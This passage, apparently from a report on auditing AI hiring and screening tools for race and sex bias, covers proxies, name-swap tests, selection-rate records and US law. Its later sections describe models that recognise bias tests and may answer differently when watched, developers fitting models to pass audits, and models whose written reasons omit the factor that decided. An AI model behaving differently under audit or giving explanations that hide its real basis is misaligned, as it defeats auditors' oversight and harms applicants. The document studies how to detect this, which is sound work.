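This only works for a proxy the auditor has thought of. A résumé contains dozens of details that could be correlated with race or sex, and the relevant one may be something nobody would suspect. There may also be no single proxy to find. Suppose that 19 small habits of phrasing each appear independently in 60% of women's résumés and 40% of men's. A guess at the writer's sex based on any one habit is right 60% of the time, while a program that guesses from the majority of the 19 is right 81% of the time. But changing one habit alters the program's guess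 only if the other 18 are evenly split, which happens in about 13% of résumés. An auditor who tested the habits one by one would find 19 weak effects and could easily dismiss them all. To change them together, the auditor would have to construct a typical résumé of the other sex, which requires a causal model or a matching of the two groups.

If the auditor finds the proxy, swapping it shows that the tool uses it but not whether it should, just as comparing inputs could not settle whether the fire brigade's lifting requirement was fair. If a tool scored applicants for a welding job, the swap would give the same result whether the tool relied on membership of a golf club or a listing on a register of qualified welders, though only the register is relevant to the job.

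Suppose that half of each group could do the job well, and that within each group club members are no better at it than non-members. The club rule then turns away 80% of the capable people in group B and 40% of those in group A, with no benefit to the employer. Cases are harder to judge when a proxy may also carry information relevant to the job. An unbroken work history, for instance, may reflect both experience and whether someone took time off to raise children. The auditor might ask whether another measure, such as total years worked, would predict performance equally well while excluding fewer women.

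### Signals in the wording

The way someone writes is a proxy that a name swap does not change. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King gave language models matched texts in African American English and Standard American English, without stating anyone's race. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to the speakers of African American English and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. When asked directly about Black people, the newest of the models gave much more favourable answers.

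That experiment was itself a swap that changed only the dialect. It worked because the researchers already suspected dialect and had texts that said the same thing in both dialects. It also raises the problem of legitimate qualifications, but only for some decisions. An employer hiring a copy editor may care about Standard English, but dialect has no bearing on whether someone committed a crime. The study shows that a model can discriminate through dialect, but the newest model it tested, GPT-4, is now several generations old, so the results don't establish how much current models do this.

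A more recent study, *Automating inequality?*, looked for such signals in résumés written by language models. Researchers at Bocconi University published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. They had six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each write 60 résumés for each of 98 US occupations, for a total of 35,280. They varied the applicant's sex and kept the other instructions the same. Then they had models score the applicants and suggest salaries.

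Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026) reports that the résumés for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, then trained a separate program to guess which sex each résumé had been written for. It was right 81% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) rightly cautions that this figure applies to the experimental texts and does not measure how well an employer could guess the sex of real applicants. People who write their own résumés may leave fewer or different traces of their sex.

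An 81% success rate also does not prove that a screening model uses the signal, since a text can contain information that has no influence on the decision. The researchers therefore separated the effect of the stated sex from the effect of the wording. The models sometimes scored the same document differently when only the stated sex changed, which an ordinary attribute swap would detect. The wording that the models had chosen also affected the scores, and a swap on the finished résumé would miss that effect.

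An auditor can measure both by making the change earlier. Let $w_M$ and $w_F$ be the texts that the writing model produces for a man and a woman with the same background, and let $g(w, s)$ be the score for text $w$ with stated sex $s$. Changing the sex before the résumé is written gives a total difference of

$$g(w_M, M) - g(w_F, F) = [g(w_M, M) - g(w_M, F)] + [g(w_M, F) - g(w_F, F)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the label and the second is the effect of the wording. A difference in qualifications cannot justify the wording effect, because the writing model received the same information about both applicants. This method works because the software created the proxy. If a woman wrote the résumé herself, the auditor has no earlier step to rerun.

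### Opposite gaps by occupation

The average gap in the Bocconi study can also mislead. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same margin where they hold more than 80%. Across all occupations the difference was close to zero, so an auditor who reported only that figure would have cleared models that favoured men for some jobs and women for others.

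Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, suggests in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It may explain some of the disagreement, since audits that cover different jobs will average different mixes of these gaps. But it cannot explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women in Gao and colleagues' audit, where both models judged applicants for the same jobs.

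Elass registered the experiment in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024) two years in advance, which makes it harder to choose measures after seeing the results. The registered main outcomes are differences between the sexes in the résumés and in screening rates. The analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the researchers had always intended to split the results by the share of women in an occupation.

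A gap of 2.7% can matter because employers who screen by score usually apply a cut-off. In a simulation of this step, women in the most male-dominated occupations passed 4.8 percentage points less often than men. If scores follow a bell curve and about half of applicants pass, a shift of only 0.12 standard deviations would produce that difference. The salary gap was smaller. When the applicant's sex was stated, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The gap reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide. When sex was indicated only by name, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 tended to suggest higher pay for women.

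Giving the models more detail about education and experience made the men's and women's résumés more alike, but the bias in scoring remained. Asking the models to be neutral changed little, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation. An employer who tries to correct a 2.7% gap with a sentence in the prompt may therefore achieve nothing or create a much larger gap in the other direction.

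### Records of real decisions

An auditor can also count whom a system selects without changing the inputs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

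Applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Employers rarely consider the rest. The games contain no name or pronoun, so an auditor has no cue to swap. If the models disadvantage a group, they must do so through proxies in how people play.

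Taken together, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar results.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios separately for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. For selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$ among $n_1$ and $n_2$ applicants, and an overall rate $\hat p$, the test statistic is

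$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}},$$

and it has to reach 1.96. Suppose a model recommends 58% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.79. With 100 applicants in each group, $z$ is about 1.7 and the position passes. With 1,000 in each group it is about 5.4 and the position fails.

| Group | Share of positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
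|---|---|---|
| Black | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The low figures for white applicants suggest that chance explains little of the adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants that remains after the correction. About 26% of applications from Black people went to positions with adverse impact on Black people, and about 15% of applications from Asian people went to positions with adverse impact on Asian people. These shares are larger than the shares of positions with adverse impact, partly because a gap is easier to detect where many people apply. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

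Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs. Each group's overall rate is 55%, so the pooled impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity, but the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.67.

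When the pymetrics positions were grouped by occupation, the impact ratios for Black and Asian applicants stayed above 0.8 in every group except architecture and engineering. Auditing each occupation separately, as Carrasco Farré advises, would have exposed the opposite gaps in the Bocconi study, but it would have missed most of the affected positions at pymetrics.

The gaps remained even though the company tries to remove bias from each model. Outside researchers whom it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation is that later applicants played differently from the people in the training data, so models that were balanced on the training data were unbalanced on the applicants.

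### The same people, rejected everywhere

Records that follow applicants from job to job can also show whether a proxy leads employers to reject the same people repeatedly. Suppose ten employers each accept 20% of group B. If their decisions are independent, a group B applicant who tries all ten has an 11% chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten use the club rule, the chance is 80%. Each employer's impact ratio would be the same in both cases.

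At pymetrics, 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average, so independent decisions would give roughly 3% and 0.02%. To test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations. But if applicants had tried only positions connected to those they had actually applied for, they would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

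Bommasani and colleagues argue that this pattern may be distinctive of screening by a single company, because employers' decisions in Kline and colleagues' résumé experiment looked independent. The comparison is weak support because the experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers judging them independently would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding about repeated rejection.

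### What selection rates leave open

Selection rates and name swaps can each miss a disparity that the other reveals. Suppose that 50% of group A and 60% of group B hold a certificate that a job requires. A tool accepts every certificate holder from group A but rejects one in six from group B because of their names. It accepts 50% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. In the earlier equation, the first sum is 0.10 and the second is −0.10. A name swap would still change the decision for one certificate holder in six.

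A low ratio does not show what caused it. Black and Asian applicants at pymetrics may have received fewer recommendations because the games measure something irrelevant that differs between groups, because the current employees used as examples were mostly white, or because the games measure traits that matter for the job and the applicants differed in them. The records cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not show how well the applicants would have worked or how accurately the models predict good work.

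They also cannot show whether the tool made hiring more or less equal. The study has no record of how the same employers would have chosen among the same applicants without pymetrics, so it cannot establish Stanford HAI's claim that such tools "increase racial bias". The researchers also did not see whom the employers hired. Selection rates also leave out people who never applied, perhaps because an advertisement put them off.

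Even the basic counts depend on applicants' recorded race, which was missing for about 60% of them, in some cases because employers had not allowed pymetrics to ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they could not count affected applicants of unknown race and had to exclude positions with too few applicants of known race. They are probably right about the totals, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race perform differently from people who don't. A swap test avoids this problem because the auditor assigns the attribute.

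Location also complicates the legal reading, because the study applies an American standard to hiring that took place partly under other countries' laws. The records place only 16% of applicants in the United States and give no country for 54%, and the most common city is London.

### Two legal questions

The Supreme Court's "change one thing" test for disparate treatment is a test of but-for causation. Swapping names in a model's input applies this test almost directly, if the auditor has ruled out chance and wording as explanations for a difference in output. Selection rates can support a claim of disparate treatment but rarely prove it.

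Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, an employee can win by showing that race was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision without it. The remedies are then more limited. Although "motive" is an awkward word for what happens in a model, a swap that lowers the model's score without changing the decision might be relevant to such a claim.

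An employer can also commit disparate treatment through a proxy, by choosing a rule because it will exclude a group. In 1910 Oklahoma introduced a literacy test for voters and exempted anyone whose ancestors could vote in 1866, when almost no Black Americans could. Changing the race on a voter's form would not have changed whether that voter had to take the test, yet the Supreme Court struck the exemption down in 1915. If the owner of the invented hiring tool picked the club to keep group B out, the evidence would be in the owner's emails, and neither a swap nor a selection rate would reveal that purpose.

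A disparate impact claim starts by comparing selection rates between groups. The threshold of 0.8 for the ratio of those rates, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from 1978 federal guidelines and helps officials decide which cases to investigate. A ratio of 0.33 would attract their attention, but the employer could still keep its selection rule by showing a business necessity, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out. The other side could then try to show that a less discriminatory procedure would serve the employer equally well. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics had such an alternative, so their results do not establish that any employer broke the law.

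Federal enforcement of this doctrine has weakened. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues still considered the order's effect on future policy unclear. The order cannot repeal the doctrine for employment because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Applicants can still sue on their own.

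New York City's Local Law 144 takes the outcome approach. It requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit that reports impact ratios, but it sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance describes vendors giving auditors data from many employers and appears to let the auditors combine it all. If so, pymetrics could have reported its pooled ratio of 0.90 without revealing that Black applicants fared much worse for some positions. Compliance is also hard to check. Employers have discretion in deciding whether the law covers their tools, so when one publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law or decided that the law doesn't apply.

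Access to records is a central dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a company whose software many employers use to handle applications. By November 2026, more than 15,000 job seekers had joined the part of the case about age, Bot Mutiny reports. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them, and says the plaintiffs have obtained no applicant data from its customers. Without records of who was scored and how, nobody can calculate selection rates by age. Swapping the stated age on test applications would not replace those records, because a long career history would still reveal an applicant's age.

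## Whether models recognise the test or are fitted to it

A name swap needs no applicant records, so outsiders can run one on any model they can send text to. Researchers have published dozens of these tests, often with the names and prompts they used. Newer models may have learned from them, so a good result might reflect familiarity with the test.

That suspicion combines the claims that a model can tell when an input belongs to a bias test, that it answers differently for that reason, and that its developer trained it to pass. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could recognise every test without changing its answers, or be trained to pass without recognising any.

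### Telling a test from ordinary use

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models using software tools to carry out tasks.

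*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones. The researchers selected up to five questions per model to bring out its ability, so the scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted.

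The answers also depended on the question. For two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said the purpose was to measure its performance, but it usually said the same transcripts came from a benchmark.

Some of this ability is only sensitivity to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on some of the original transcripts. The best scored 0.71, and 24 did better than chance. It then tested them on prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, so that some ordinary requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like chat. The best score fell to 0.62. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.68 to 0.51, because it classified almost everything in exam format as a test. Recognition by format or by purpose could distort an audit, but an auditor can more easily avoid recognition by format.

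A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it has not recognised the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activations of six open models could be used to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign that the model had noticed the test.

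Very few of these transcripts came from bias tests. Li and colleagues included 11 decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues and 10 from a Korean bias test, but did not report results for them separately.

### Does recognition change the answers?

An audit could miss most of a model's bias even if the model recognises tests imperfectly, provided it behaves differently when it detects one. Suppose a model favours one group by 5 points but treats the groups alike whenever it classifies a request as a test. Suppose also that it correctly flags 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real requests for tests, which is roughly what an AUROC just under 0.9 allows. The audit would then measure a gap of 1 point, while real applicants would face a gap of 4.

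The evidence that models behave like this is mixed. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that moving models' activations towards or away from test awareness changed their behaviour on safety tasks, and that the effect differed between models. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

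Nayan and colleagues' results show why a change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. They gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better under observation. But adding that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Perhaps both additions made the models more cautious.

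In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested six open models for gender bias. They gave the models prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how the models divided their probability among "he", "she" and "they". Only some of the prompts mentioned gender. For example, one asked for the first word that came to mind on hearing the attribute, and another asked for the first "gendered pronoun". The researchers also varied whether the prompt contained an instruction of the kind common in tests.

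They measured the change between two versions of a prompt as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g}|P_1(g)-P_2(g)|,$$

where $g$ runs over the three pronouns. If "he" falls from 60% to 20%, "they" rises from 20% to 60% and "she" stays at 20%, the result is 0.4, because 40% of the probability has moved. Mentioning gender produced an average change of about 0.6 in most of the models, though Llama 3.1 8B barely reacted. Adding an instruction usually had a smaller effect. The probability moved mainly from "he" to "they", while the change for "she" varied between models.

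Some change is unsurprising, because asking for a gendered pronoun is different from asking for a word. But "they" is gender-neutral, so a literal reading of the request should have favoured "he" or "she", and the models instead shifted towards "they". Only 1.5% of the continuations that used "they" went on to state the person's gender, so the neutral pronoun rarely just postponed a guess. Gao and Kreiss also made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests, which changed the measured bias and sometimes reversed it.

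The paper does not conclude that the models knew they were being tested. Texts that discuss gender bias, including published tests, probably use "they" more than other texts do, and a model could learn that pattern without any notion of a test. Under either explanation, a result from a prompt that looks like a gender test may not hold for ordinary prompts. The experiment is more relevant to audits that state gender or race outright than to name swaps, which need not mention either.

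### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Audits can also make a comparison obvious by showing the model several people at once. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how much this matters, using appeals for help with medical bills, rent and education in which names signalled each person's race and sex. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, and divided $10,000 among the people in a group.

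When the models rated claimants one at a time, they slightly favoured minorities. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When the models ranked claimants, Asian claimants came 0.067 places below White ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 places below, while Black claimants ranked about the same as White ones. Lukk argues that such differences in format help explain why earlier audits disagreed about the direction of bias.

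The reversal is less general than that suggests. The confidence interval for the Hispanic penalty includes zero, so only Asian claimants clearly gained in one format and lost in the other. The effects are also small. A penalty of 0.067 places amounts to dropping one place in about one in 15 rankings.

The pattern was more striking when models divided money. In the transparent version, the appeals in a group were identical except for the names, and the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting the money equally in only about a third of the groups that varied race. In the disguised version, the appeals also described different situations, which Lukk balanced across the races. The median model split the money equally in only 2% of the groups that varied race. The average gap rose from $36 to $121 between White and other claimants, and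 from $25 to $102 between men and women.

Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the transparent audit or responded to its resemblance to bias tests in their training data. They may also have split the money equally because that is the right answer when only the name differs. Lukk replies that this principle should hold however obvious the comparison is, yet the same models produced gaps in the disguised version. Lukk also argues that the equal splits were a response to race and sex in particular, not to near-identical appeals in general, because models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical appeals gave different causes for the need, such as a layoff or drinking. But many people would accept the cause as a reason to give more or less, so a better control would vary a detail that should be as irrelevant as the name.

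The $121 figure may also include a good deal of noise, because it is an average of absolute gaps. Chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel in such an average. Each model judged 840 groups of seven types, or about 120 per type. If payments varied with a standard deviation of $1,000 for reasons unrelated to race, a model with no racial preference would still show an expected absolute gap between two races of

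$$\$1{,}000 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{120}} \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \approx \$103.$$

The $1,000 figure is invented, and the real variation may be smaller. But equal splits allow almost none of this noise, so the transparent gap would be smaller than the disguised one even if the models had no bias.

### Identical candidates with different hobbies

Vohra and Ravikiran added the missing controls. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, asking them to judge applications in hiring, lending and emergency triage by rating them, answering yes or no, or ranking four at a time. Some rankings compared four applications that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood, with all the names from the same race and sex. Others compared applications that differed in quality, again with names from a single group, which shows how large a racial gap the method measures when none exists.

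In separate sessions, the researchers showed the models their own earlier requests and asked what each request was for. They asked this both as a multiple-choice question and as an open-ended one.

| Applications ranked together | All four tied | Called a fairness test (multiple choice) | Called a fairness test (own words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical except for race of name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
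| Identical except for hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different, with names of several races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models recognised the transparent audits almost every time, but their ties do not prove that they were concealing a racial preference. They also tied candidates who differed in a hobby, where there was no racial preference to conceal. The instructions allowed equal ranks, and a careful human reviewer would probably also give equal ranks to four identical applications.

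They do not disprove it either. The models described the hobby comparisons as fairness tests just as often as the racial ones, so identical content and apparent recognition always occurred together. Separating their effects would require identical applications that models do not take for a test. Meanwhile, a comparison that always ends in a tie does not show how the model would choose between applicants who differ.

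The multiple-choice question greatly overstated recognition. One of its five options was a test of fairness or demographic bias, and models chose it for 74% of the rankings in the last row, which contained no comparison between groups. When models answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias in only 5% of those cases. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The lower bound depends on a keyword search that nobody has validated independently.

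Most name audits, including Gao and colleagues' test of fourteen models, show the model one application at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this, no model identified the request as a fairness test without being asked. When asked in a multiple-choice question, models identified it as one at rates from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the false alarms make these rates hard to trust. So the near-universal recognition of transparent rankings is a poor reason to dismiss single-application audits.

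### How much the null result rules out

None of the 36 planned comparisons of race and sex was significant after correction. This could mean that the models had little bias or that the audit was too insensitive to find it. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings, with known sizes in standard deviations, and tested whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
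|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found planted disparities of 0.25 or more but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067 places would be only about 0.06 standard deviations here. Planted disparities also test only the analysis, so they cannot show whether the models detected the names or inferred what they signalled.

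For hiring, the researchers collected another 12,000 ranked applications after seeing the first results. The combined data rule out a difference between Black and White names larger than about 0.05 places. The penalty Lukk reported was larger, but it was for Asian claimants, and Black claimants had shown none in rankings. The lending and triage rankings received no extra data and could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.13 places for lending and 0.23 for triage, so a penalty of the size Lukk found could easily have gone unnoticed.

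The ratings are consistent with a small preference for Black applicants. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the advantage that Lukk found, and in lending 0.045 points higher. Both intervals excluded zero before the correction for multiple tests. In triage the difference was close to zero. Two models that repeated the hiring ratings with reasoning switched on showed almost no difference, although they had favoured Black names by 0.075 points with reasoning off.

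Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's own appeals on their five models. The results pointed in the same directions as Lukk's, but the intervals were too wide to exclude zero, so the two audits do not flatly contradict each other. They differ in subject matter, and Vohra and Ravikiran's instructions explicitly allowed ties, which makes a slight leaning less likely to affect the order.

Candidate order mattered at least as much as any demographic effect the audit could measure. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic difference. These estimates are too uncertain to show that order matters more. An auditor can cancel the effect by rotating the order, but an employer who always lists applicants alphabetically would repeatedly favour the same people.

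The null result is also limited in scope. The audit used 12 invented profiles per field, signalled race and sex only through names, and ran most of the models with reasoning switched off. Other cues, richer applications or a company's own instructions could produce gaps that the audit did not find.

### Training a model to pass

A model that training has fitted to a bias test can pass without recognising the test. Gao and Kreiss quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A swap test is informative as long as a model that treats names alike is also likely to treat groups fairly in other ways. Once a developer trains a model to give equal answers under different names, it can do so without any change in how it treats groups otherwise, and the test result is no longer evidence of that treatment.

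Removing names from applications is the simplest example of this. If a tool never receives the name, its flip rate and net gap are zero, apart from random variation, whichever names the auditor tries. But any proxies remain. The hypothetical tool that accepts only club members would have the same impact ratio with or without names on the applications, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine open models that the prose of anonymised résumés still reveals demographic identity.

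If a tool was rejecting people because of their names, removing the names fixes that problem and benefits applicants. But the employer cannot then cite the perfect swap result as evidence that the rest of the tool is fair, because removing the names guaranteed that result.

Training can also fit a model to a particular audit. A developer might take the 40 names from a published audit, create pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and train the model until it gives the same answer to both applications in each pair. The model might learn to ignore names in general, or only to treat those 40 alike. Repeating the audit with the same names would not show which it had learned, but using new names would.

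Researchers have openly trained models on material from bias tests. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) used the test set of StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, as training data and kept a different part for testing. This is a legitimate way to develop a method, but a high StereoSet score from a model trained this way shows little about how it behaves on other material. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one targeted bias can make others worse. A developer who optimises for a race test could produce a model that passes it but is more biased about religion.

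Test material can also get into training data by accident when developers collect text from the web. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) checked whether this had happened with four bias datasets and found no sign of it. Its method examines the words in a passage that a model finds least predictable, because even these tend to be fairly predictable if the model has seen the passage before. No such method is conclusive, and this check covered only the initial stage of training, whereas developers usually teach models to avoid bias later.

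Outsiders can't easily establish whether commercial developers have trained on name swaps, because developers rarely publish their training data. The nearly neutral results of some recent models could reflect such training or a general reduction in bias. Lukk suggests studying models such as Olmo, whose training data are public. A developer can also build a system to behave differently under audit, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model to do so.

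### Defences and their costs

Disguising the comparison makes an audit much harder to recognise, but the auditor gives up the exact pairs that make swap tests attractive. As in the experiments on employers, the auditor can then estimate the average gap between groups but cannot say which decision changed because of a name. Estimates also become less precise. In hiring, the smallest difference Vohra and Ravikiran could detect was 0.05 standard deviations in single ratings but 0.22 in disguised rankings, and they needed the extra 12,000 ranked applications to reduce the latter to 0.07.

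A disguised audit must also give each group equally good applications, which is easy to get wrong. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, the applications with Black names had an average baseline rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. The result looked like a penalty for Black applicants until the researchers compared names on the same applications.

Submitting each application in a separate session keeps the exact pairs, hides the comparison from the model, and takes almost no extra effort. The company that runs the model can still notice the comparison, because the two requests are nearly identical.

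New test material protects against fitting. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, keeps the answers to its test questions private. Private answers would not help with a swap test, because everyone knows that the desired answer is the same decision for both names. The auditor has to keep the names and applications secret instead, which prevents other researchers from checking the audit or repeating it on another model. As a compromise, an auditor could publish half the names and hold the rest in reserve. A clearly larger gap on the reserved names would suggest that the developer had fitted the model to the published ones. But using half as many names per group increases the error from differences between individual names by about 40%.

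Real cases are harder for a company to tell apart from ordinary traffic, but they contain personal data, and one hospital or employer may have too few of them. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose that many organisations query a model with their own cases and share only the counts. Their method compares selection rates, but organisations could pool swap-test results the same way, by adding up the pairs that favoured each name.

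This approach requires everyone to trust the reported counts. In a simulation with 20 honest participants and a true gap of 23 percentage points, two dishonest ones were enough to make the model appear fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore give less weight to participants whose reports are inconsistent from one round to the next, which reduced the error by up to 78%. Small dishonest changes remain a problem when a model is close to the fairness threshold. Each organisation must also pay for its queries.

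Placebo comparisons and planted disparities help an auditor interpret both positive and null results, but they use up requests. Half of Vohra and Ravikiran's original ranking requests contained no racial contrast. Gao and Kreiss recommend mixing in filler questions and reporting the range of results over many prompts, which multiplies the number of requests again.

Auditors can also ask the model whether it recognised the test, which is fairly cheap. Li and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments, including selecting questions for each model, would cost roughly $4,500 to $9,000 in model fees, depending on bulk discounts. An auditor who already has transcripts would pay only for the extra questions. The answers are hard to rely on, because a question that mentions testing may suggest the idea to the model, and nobody has verified that models answer it honestly.

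Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition of the test directly and see whether its answers change. Customers of commercial models rarely have that access. The intervention can also damage the model's output. When Heidari and colleagues altered the activations linked to test awareness in Qwen3-32B, some settings made the model return empty responses. An auditor who finds a different gap after such an intervention has to show that the model was still working normally.

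## Checking swaps against stated reasons and internal representations

A swap can show that a decision depends on a name or a stated sex, but not how the model reached the decision. Many models write out their reasons, so an auditor can check whether the factor that changed the decision appears among them. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also keep the text the same and change how the model represents the attribute.

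### Reasons that leave out the deciding factor

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. In 100 trials the model chose A 26% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose A 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never sex. In one explanation it preferred the younger woman for her problem-solving, and in another, after the swap, it preferred the older woman for her experience.

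Miles Turpin and colleagues documented the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted features in prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, and the models gave that answer without mentioning the feature. As Matton and colleagues describe, Turpin's team also took ambiguous questions from a bias test, each about two people, and added weak evidence about each person, such as a remark or an action. The models sometimes made a stereotyped choice and cited the weak evidence as the reason.

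Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the comparison for hiring, lending and university admissions. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might affect decisions. For each feature, a model then writes two versions of every application tested, one that promotes the feature and one that removes or reverses it. The audited model decides on both versions and explains each decision. The researchers use McNemar's test, with a threshold adjusted for the number of features, to check whether the decisions favour one version. Another language model reads the explanations in pairs where the two decisions differ. If the feature has a significant effect and the explanations cite it in at most 30% of those pairs, the researchers call it an "unverbalized bias".

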